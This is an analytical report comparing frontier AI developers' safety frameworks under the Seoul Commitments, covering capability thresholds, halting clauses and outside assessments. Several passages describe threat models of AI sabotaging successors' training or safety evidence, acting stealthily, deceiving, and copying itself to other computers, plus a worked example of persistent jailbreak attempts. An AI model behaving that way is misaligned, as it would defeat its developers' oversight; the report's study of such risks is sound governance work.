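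Chinese companies may see less need to publish a framework because they answer to regulators. Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required providers of many public-facing AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The Future of Life Institute warns against judging Chinese companies by assumptions from the United States and Europe, where voluntary self-governance and public documents matter more. That caution is fair when judging how safe the companies are, but their thresholds are still missing. Zhang and colleagues find that the Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes, and they recommend that regulators require frontier developers to adopt frameworks like those pledged in Seoul.

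### The companies that never signed

DeepSeek and Alibaba are the two companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that never signed the Commitments. Baidu, ByteDance and the German developer Aleph Alpha are not among the twenty signatories either, though Aleph Alpha has signed the EU code. None of these companies made the pledge to halt, so none has broken it by lacking thresholds.

DeepSeek did not sign the Commitments, but it has reportedly tested its models for some of the same dangers, including the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did not disclose these evaluations. Outsiders therefore can't tell what result, if any, would make DeepSeek hold a model back.

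Signing has made little visible difference to the companies that then published no framework. On safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave a D- to both signatory Z.ai and non-signatory Alibaba, and an F to both signatory Mistral and non-signatory DeepSeek. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project had warned in February 2025 that companies could benefit from the reputation that safety promises bring without keeping those promises. Sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai could still point to their signatures, but neither had a public threshold that required it to halt.

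## Where did each company set its thresholds?

METR found no capability thresholds in three of the twelve published frameworks, those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. These three describe risks and safeguards but do not name a level of capability that would call for stronger safeguards, so it is hard to say what would trigger the companies' pledge to halt.

The wording also changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but still used the old ratings in November, when it classed a new model as "Critical" (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). METR compared the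 other ten frameworks in December 2025, and any of those companies may have revised its thresholds since.

### Anthropic

Anthropic sets four thresholds. The first is for AI that can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is for AI that can help a well-resourced team make new ones. The third is for AI systems with enough access and enough skill at deception to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects that danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The fourth is for AI that automates research and development (R&D). Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks that version 2.2 covered.

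The R&D threshold is the most elaborate. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change.

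Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so one year at double the rate must bring about 81.

Anthropic compares the new rate of progress with two baselines: the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. As a hypothetical example, suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 9 to 3 without AI's help, and AI tools bring it back up to 9. AI has then more than doubled the rate, but progress is no faster than it used to be, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It wants to catch the start of a process in which each improvement speeds up the next, and a steady trend gives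 less reason to expect one.

### OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical threshold presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

At OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave this description in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, when it first placed a model at this level.

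OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds measure how much a model speeds up AI research. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI, for several months, produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

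OpenAI's Critical level is a far higher bar than Anthropic's threshold, requiring progress at five times the old speed rather than double. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, five years of progress in one year would be a gain of 9⁵, or 59,049 times. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines, but AI could accelerate research well past Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's Critical level.

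OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI can therefore leave out a serious risk if nobody knows how to measure it.

Under the Seoul commitments, a threshold also depends on what counts as adequate mitigation. OpenAI deploys a model rated High only once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the resulting standard "super vague" because it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

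In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Microsoft's policy has the same name. The OpenAI document's definition of systemic risk covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from developing, storing, using or deploying OpenAI's most advanced models. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older framework "remains the foundation", so High and Critical are still the thresholds to compare a model with.

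### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Its list of risks is the broadest of the five main frameworks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning R&D, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. None of the other four frameworks has a separate threshold for manipulation.

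Meta sets thresholds only for cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It starts from catastrophic outcomes, describes the scenarios that could produce them, and assesses how much a model would help someone carry one out. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, while less help counts as high or moderate. Meta calls these "risk thresholds", but METR classes them as capability thresholds. That seems right, since Meta measures what the model adds to an attacker's abilities, not how likely an attack is.

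xAI divides its risks into malicious use and loss of control, and relies on test scores more than most of the others do. In August 2025 it set two limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries", which are questions on dangerous subjects that it should refuse. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass.

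These numerical limits are unusually clear and easy for outsiders to check, but xAI described them as thresholds it "may utilize", which is not quite a commitment to follow them.

### The other seven companies

The table shows the position in December 2025, using METR's classification.

| Company | Risk areas | Form of threshold | Example in the company's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI R&D | Critical capability thresholds | "model capabilities within specified risk domains that could cause severe public safety risks" |
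| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Four capability levels, from low to critical | "meaningful uplift to an expert's ability to develop a highly dangerous novel threat" |
| G42 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Capability thresholds | "Enabling an individual with only introductory biology experience in developing a biological weapon" |
| Magic | Cyberattacks, AI R&D, autonomous replication, biological weapons | Illustrative capability levels, with benchmark scores | "a non-expert malicious actor can synthesize a viable pandemic agent" |
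| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale | Risk categories based on capabilities, intended use and autonomy | No capability threshold |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | No capability threshold | None |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, insecure code | No capability threshold | None |

Amazon's example is its general definition of a threshold, while the others describe particular dangers. Magic's "autonomous replication" is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there.

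Cohere lists serious harms, but mostly ones that ordinary software companies also have to manage. It is the only one of the twelve companies whose risk areas do not include biological or chemical weapons. Because the other eleven cover them, these weapons are the best subject for comparing the frameworks.

### How five companies measure the same danger

All five main frameworks cover the possibility that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. They differ on whom the model must help to cross the threshold, how much it must help, and what that help is compared with.

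| Company | Who gets the help | What the model must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with basic relevant training | Give "meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
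| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Help enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Meta, critical | Low-skilled to expert groups, depending on the scenario | "Uniquely enable" the scenario | Other means available to them |
| xAI | Anyone who asks | Answer at least one in 20 restricted queries | Nothing |

A hypothetical model helps biology graduates complete laboratory work on a known pathogen. Most of them would fail at this work without the model. With its safeguards on, the model answers 3% of restricted queries.

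OpenAI would probably place this model at High if the graduates did much worse with tools from 2021. Anthropic would also have to judge whether the pathogen could cause a catastrophe, because its threshold excludes weapons with only local effects. Google DeepMind would need to estimate the extra harm the model is likely to cause, which depends partly on how many people would try to use it. Meta might decide that the model had not reached the critical level if the graduates could get equally good help elsewhere, so its answer could change when another developer releases a model. The model would pass xAI's test, since 3% is below one in 20.

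The invented model passes xAI's test because xAI measures how often a model answers with safeguards in place, while the other companies start with what a model could do for an attacker and then consider safeguards. The answer rate gives little indication of how much damage one answer could do. A determined user can also keep asking. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering each rewording of a question, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but a low answer rate over a list of questions is still a weak guide to what a persistent attacker could obtain.

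The companies also differ on more advanced weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Meta has one scenario in which a well-resourced group speeds up work on a new agent, and another in which skilled people produce a known agent on a larger scale.

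Anthropic has made its threshold for new weapons more specific. In version 2.2, a model met it by substantially helping the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. Since May 2026, a model meets it only if a well-resourced team could use it to complete a project that would otherwise require hiring one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic says such a team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and that the weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Someone could design a test around that description, though it would be difficult and alarming to run.

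### The few numbers on harm

Of the five companies, only OpenAI and xAI give a general figure for how much harm counts. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the current one, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The financial figure dates from the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which referred to the death or severe harm of "many individuals" without giving a number.

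xAI's figures are much lower. In its August 2025 framework it drew the line at more than a hundred deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and cost $5 billion would count for xAI but fall short of OpenAI's definition.

Neither company attaches a probability to its figure, so neither figure is a risk threshold. If two models could each cause a thousand deaths, but the chance was one in ten for one and one in a million for the other, no reasonable company would treat them alike. OpenAI relies on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" to distinguish such cases.

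Anthropic has chosen not to give a general figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, to refer to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It addresses specific legal limits, such as those in California's law, in separate documents.

### What paragraph II asks for

Under Paragraph II, companies should give examples of their thresholds, explain the reasoning behind them, seek outside input, and have a way to tell when a model has breached them. The companies do best on examples. Meta's scenarios, Microsoft's four levels and Anthropic's description of a well-resourced team all give readers some idea of what would worry each company. Magic calls its levels "illustrative" and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

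The companies' explanations for their thresholds are less complete. OpenAI gives its criteria for choosing risks, Google DeepMind describes working back from a harm to a capability, and Anthropic publishes a changelog explaining its revisions. These help explain why a company worries about biological weapons, but not why a "meaningful" amount of help is too much, or why OpenAI uses a figure of thousands of deaths and xAI a hundred.

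There is little sign that governments are helping to set thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of each danger. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the policy. No government has a role in that procedure. Magic promises to take input from "relevant experts" on its tests. The lack of a visible government role is weak evidence of a broken promise, because officials may have advised companies privately and the companies agreed in paragraph II to seek government input only "as appropriate". But the public cannot tell whether any government considers the thresholds acceptable.

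### Can anyone tell when a threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic's R&D threshold tested the last requirement in 2026. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic then reworded the threshold twice. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. In July it excluded cases like the invented one above, in which AI only makes up for a slowdown. It acknowledged in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

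METR, which had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

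The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold of two lies well inside that range, so the estimate could hardly settle whether the company had crossed it. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

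In an amendment to its share prospectus, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this too. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's definition covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

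Including expectations makes sense for an early warning, because by the time a series of models shows that progress has doubled, the research behind them is over. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, Zinner notes, and Anthropic has not told the public how much acceleration it expects or when.

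The UK government advised in 2023 that observers with the same information should agree on whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic's R&D threshold falls short of that standard, even though it is one of the most carefully defined in the industry. Anthropic nevertheless kept the threshold after finding it hard to measure, let an outside organisation examine private data, and eventually declared the threshold met. A company with a vaguer threshold could have avoided deciding whether it had been met.

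### The SaferAI study

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers from SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks on each of 65 weighted criteria and published every score with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

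Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The ceiling was lowest, at 39%, in the category that includes thresholds, risk analysis and evaluation. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. None stated it as a probability combined with a severity, and none documented how it had set it. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

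The researchers scored versions of the frameworks from 2025, so the results do not cover Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. They looked more at whether a framework contained a commitment than at how good the commitment was, and a company may do more or less in practice than it writes down. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They had also helped with G42's framework, so they were not entirely independent of the companies they graded.

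Their benchmark is also aspirational. They took the criteria from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which developed their methods over decades, and accept that low scores "may be natural" for such a young industry. A score of 18% therefore does not mean a company has kept 18% of its Seoul promises. The finding about risk tolerance is more relevant to those promises, because paragraph II also requires companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds.

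### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds?

SaferAI's researchers want each company to start by setting a tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept. The company would then use that tolerance to choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a biology test, and a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once a model reaches that score. Finally, it would explain why meeting the standard keeps the risk below the tolerance.

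They give two reasons for stating a risk tolerance. A company that states none still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot examine that choice. A stated tolerance also makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards. Everyone can see the acceptable chance of a disaster rise from 1% to 2%, but a change from "significant" help to "substantial" help is much harder to interpret.

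The companies reply that the science does not yet support numerical thresholds. Microsoft says qualitative ones offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because its most accurate tests change often and tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early.

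Anthropic's early experience suggests that a precise number does not make models safer if nobody can measure it. The first version of its policy required a safety buffer, so that tests would flag a model while it still had to be scaled up sixfold to reach a dangerous capability. A year later, the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a dangerous capability. It dropped the figure in October 2024.

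The deaths a model could add are hard to estimate because they depend on how many people try to misuse it, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten people a year try to make a certain weapon. Each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without an AI model and a 0.5% chance with one, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.4% = 0.04 attacks a year, or 400 expected deaths. The figure is 40 if only one person tries and 4,000 if a hundred do.

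A company can run trials to estimate how much its model improves an attacker's chances, but it has no good way to count the attackers. A capability threshold is easier to apply because it covers only what the company can study. To decide how much help is too much, the company still has to assume something about the number of attackers, and it rarely publishes that assumption.

The companies' reply is therefore a stronger argument about measuring risk than about deciding how much risk to accept. Estimates of the chance of an attack may be poor for years, but deciding what chance would be acceptable is a value judgement that no experiment will settle. OpenAI and xAI have already said how many deaths they would consider severe. They could also say how likely those deaths would have to be before they stopped, and publish their estimates of that likelihood as wide ranges.

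## What do the companies say they will do if safeguards fail?

A framework's halting clause covers what the company will do if a model meets a threshold and the safeguards are not good enough. The halt pledge implies that this clause should commit the company to stopping both development and deployment until the remaining risk is below the threshold. Most published clauses are weaker than that in at least one respect.

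In December 2025, by METR's count, nine of the twelve published frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories had conditions for both parts of the pledge: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

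That count is generous, because METR included any passage about halting, however vague. SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is stricter. Its criterion 2.2.4 scores companies on whether they commit to pausing if they cannot bring their safeguards up to the required standard. No company scored above 50%, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. The researchers found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing, and that it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto. They accept that this discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain, but it leaves outsiders unsure what a company would do.

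In 2026, Anthropic backed away from its promise to pause even if other companies did not. The other eleven companies differ mainly in what they would stop, how firmly they say so, and what would let them start again.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has separate rules for releasing a model and for building it. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but it can keep developing such a model if it has suitable security controls. The requirement to "halt further development" applies only at the Critical threshold and lasts until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", in METR's quotation of the policy.

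OpenAI lists the halt among what it calls safeguard guidelines, but words it as an instruction, without "may." The condition for resuming is less strict, because OpenAI only has to specify safeguards, which a company can do long before they work. On this sentence alone, OpenAI could resume training once it had written down what safeguards would be good enough.

Another passage makes up for most of that by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development" when a model under development reaches Critical, whatever OpenAI's plans for release. Describing safeguards on paper would not reduce those risks, so the two passages together come close to requiring working safeguards. OpenAI also wants additional safeguards for a model that it only forecasts will reach Critical, which means preparations should begin before a test shows that the model has reached that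 level.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, decides whether to stop. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend better ones or a more limited release. But the leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and can reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leadership's power to override the group.

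Someone in any company has to make the final decision, and it is rarely an adviser. But the pledge forbids going ahead when the residual risk is at or above the threshold, and a power to accept "any" residual risk has no such limit. Its only limit is the requirement to minimise the risk "sufficiently", and the people who want to release the model are the ones who interpret that word.

This clause comes from the April 2025 version, which also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors release. When OpenAI first classified a model as Critical in September 2026, it had begun to rewrite that version but had not yet replaced it.

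### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets out when the company may go ahead with a model, but not when it must stop. A model that has reached no threshold is acceptable for further development and deployment. A model that has reached a threshold for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, is acceptable if safeguards have reduced the residual risk of harm to an "acceptable level" and if the security around its weights either meets a recommended level or is adequate for some other reason.

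Google DeepMind's condition about residual risk from misuse is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". If the safeguards against misuse fail, the company cannot release the model, but it can keep training it and using it in-house. That is defensible for misuse, since outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. It is harder to defend for AI that automates AI research, because much of the danger arises inside the company. The condition for that risk also covers "high-risk internal deployment", but not further development.

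That leaves security as the only condition on development, and it has exceptions. The company can judge its security adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Google DeepMind's list of conditions also omits what happens when they fail. The company writes that it will deem a model acceptable "if" the conditions hold, not "only if" they do. This hardly matters for release, because another passage allows external deployment "only after" the appropriate part of the company's governance has judged the residual risk acceptable. The list has no such requirement for development. METR counted the equivalent passage in the previous version as a condition for halting both development and deployment, which is the natural reading but a charitable one.

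The Future of Life Institute found that several internal councils review risk plans, but it found no named decision-maker and could not tell which body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The first came out four days before the companies signed the Commitments. Version 3.0, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), already exempted development from the condition on residual risk. The table compares version 3.0 with its successor.

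| Subject | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a model is acceptable | "if, for example" the conditions hold | "if" the conditions hold |
| How far the risk must fall | To "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk" | To "an acceptable level" |
| Where safeguards against misuse are not required | "further development" | "internal deployment or further development" |
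| Internal use that needs safeguards, for AI that automates research | "large scale" | "high-risk" |
| Misalignment | No explicit criteria for accepting the risk | A threshold with criteria |

Most of these changes make the framework firmer. Under version 3.0 the conditions were only examples, so the company could have found a model acceptable on grounds it had not published. The old standard was also nearly circular, since it required a level of risk proportionate to the risk. Replacing "large scale" with "high-risk" means the framework covers small but dangerous internal projects and excludes large but harmless ones. Version 3.0 already required these safeguards "only for external deployment", so the reference to internal deployment is not a new exemption.

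The treatment of misalignment changed the most. Version 3.0 described its thresholds for models that might undermine human control as "exploratory" and attached no consequences to them. Version 3.1 introduces Tracked Capability Levels, a lower set of thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe. One of them covers a model's ability to act stealthily. A model that reaches it is acceptable if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if the company judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Again, this test applies to release and high-risk internal use but not to further development, although deception may first appear in training.

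An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the new thresholds and higher security standards. But it finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement.

### Meta

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* had one of the plainest halting clauses. If a model reached the critical level and Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would "stop development". For models at the high level, one step below critical, the instruction was "Do not release".

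The clause came with a procedure, which METR quotes. Meta would pause development as soon as a model appeared to "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. It would reduce the risk to a moderate level if it could, then investigate whether any other barrier would still prevent an attacker from causing a catastrophe. If it found none, it would keep development paused and look for mitigations until it had identified adequate ones. If it found one, it would add new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again.

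That last step makes some sense, because a model that helps with part of an attack may not make the whole attack possible. For example, a model might explain how to grow a pathogen to an attacker who still has no way to spread it. But the step also lets Meta rewrite its test while a model is failing it, and a scenario added during the pause hardly meets the Commitments' "pre-defined" requirement.

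Meta might also have avoided triggering its clause by changing how it planned to release a model. A model counted as critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so one that was critical if Meta published its weights might not have been critical if Meta offered it only through its own servers.

On 7 April 2026 Meta published version 2 of its framework under a new name, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It adds a section on loss of control, with two stages of testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk reviews the residual risk and can then ask for more testing, require more mitigations or approve the model for deployment. Either can delay a model for a long time by repeatedly requiring mitigations, but none of the three options is to stop development, which the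 older framework had promised to do.

The institute's reviewers concluded that Meta had gone back on its commitment to pause. They also criticised the new framework for narrowing the risks it covers, leaving thresholds undisclosed and giving the board no power over deployment. The grading sheets show that, for chemical and biological weapons, Meta no longer discloses what test result would count as too dangerous, so a promise to stop at that level would be hard to check even if Meta had retained it.

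### xAI

xAI has no clause on halting development. For deployment, it has the two numerical limits described earlier, one for restricted queries and one for lying. xAI calls these its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", so a model that failed them should stay unreleased.

xAI weakens that conclusion by adding that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A model could therefore fail the test and go out anyway. The pledge has no exception for benefits, and nearly every commercial model has some.

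The strongest action xAI mentions is that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". It lists this with revoking users' accounts and notifying the authorities as ways to prevent an unjustified increase in risk. These are responses to problems with a system that is already running. They could be valuable in an emergency, and few other companies describe their emergency responses so concretely. But the pledge is supposed to prevent a company from releasing a system whose risks it cannot mitigate, and the word "may" leaves xAI free to keep such a system running.

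The Future of Life Institute found no defined authority over deployment decisions at xAI, no advisory group and no audit. One reviewer called the company's thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute recommends that xAI tie the thresholds to specific mitigations and deployment decisions.

xAI's framework began as a draft in February 2025. The full version of 20 August 2025 was still the one the institute assessed in June 2026, after Google DeepMind and Meta had both issued new ones.

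### The other seven companies

The table gives the position in December 2025, from the passages METR collected.

| Company | What the clause covers | Operative words | When work can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Development and deployment | "will pause" | When mitigation practices have caught up with the risk |
| G42 | Development and deployment | Development "must be paused", deployment "must be restricted" | Not stated, presumably when the mitigations reach the required level |
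| Amazon | Deployment | "will not deploy" | When Amazon has "identified and implemented" additional safeguards |
| Magic | Development | "will halt", or in the worst case "delaying or pausing" | When its tests are ready, or it has mitigated or contained the danger |
| NVIDIA | Development | "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | Not stated |
| Naver | Deployment | "should not be deployed" | Not stated |
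| Cohere | Neither | None | Not applicable |

Microsoft's clause is the closest to the Seoul text. It covers both development and deployment, uses "will", and applies to any risk the company finds under its framework and cannot sufficiently mitigate. The pledge would be much easier to apply if every signatory had used the same wording.

Amazon's clause covers only deployment, but it has the clearest condition for resuming, which is that the additional safeguards must exist. OpenAI's halting sentence requires only that the company has specified them, and Meta's older framework required only that they had been identified, which can happen long before they work.

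G42 must pause work on a model's capabilities if it can't secure the model well enough against theft. If it can't prevent users from misusing the model, it only has to restrict deployment, which could mean anything from a smaller release to no release.

Magic has the most unusual trigger, which is a lack of tests. Once one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming skill, Magic must have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. If those tests aren't ready, it "will halt further model development" until they are. The Seoul pledge doesn't require a halt over missing tests, since it applies only once a company knows that a model meets a threshold. Magic also promises protective measures before it publicly deploys a model that codes better than any existing one, but METR does not count this as a halting condition.

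The remaining clauses commit the companies to little. Naver describes a case in which it should not deploy a system but introduces it with the words "in theory". NVIDIA doesn't define when a pause is necessary. As for who decides, SaferAI's study scored companies on whether they have a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and at least half got zero. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% because they mention a related role without describing it in detail.

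### The same failure under different clauses

A hypothetical case illustrates these differences. Partway through developing a model, a company finds that the model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. Testers get past its refusal training every time, and better safeguards are six months away. The weights are secure, and nobody outside the company has access to the model.

Microsoft would pause training and release until it had better safeguards. Meta, under its 2025 framework, would also have paused training if the beginner couldn't get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI would probably rate the model High, so it would hold back the release but continue training. Google DeepMind could do the same and also use the model internally. Amazon would not deploy the model, and G42 would restrict deployment, but neither would have to stop developing it. xAI might find that the model still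 passed its test by refusing enough of the questions on xAI's own list.

Continuing to train a model would not necessarily break the pledge, because keeping it in-house may bring the risk below the threshold. The companies that promise to stop training in this case promise more than the Seoul text strictly requires.

If the weights are instead so poorly protected that a capable thief could take them, the case for stopping development is much stronger, because further training makes the stolen model more useful. G42 would have to pause. Google DeepMind could no longer deem the model acceptable for further development, unless it judged its security adequate on other grounds. OpenAI requires security controls during development at the High level, but it explicitly requires a halt only at Critical. Amazon promises to apply security measures once a model crosses a threshold, but if they fail,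 it commits only to not deploying the model.

### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if redlines are approached", and that some of the companies had made their pledges depend on competitors.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only the areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

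SaferAI supplied some of the index's evidence on frameworks and designed the indicators for that area. The index and SaferAI's study are therefore not fully independent, so their shared finding that commitments have weakened is less persuasive than if two groups had reached it independently.

The claim about pausing also rests on fewer people than the headline suggests. The experts did not vote on it, and in the detailed findings the institute attributes each of the judgements on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to "one reviewer".

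The companies' own wording supports the claim to different degrees. The reviewer objects that OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to competitors. That weakens the commitment, but the instruction to halt development at Critical remains. The reviewer found that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions. The exemption for development fits that finding, but it was already in version 3.0, so the retreat had happened by September 2025. The 2026 update was mostly an improvement. Meta's change from "will stop development" to the three options in its new framework also supports the claim. The institute's recommendations suggest a similar ranking, since it asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their earlier pause commitments.

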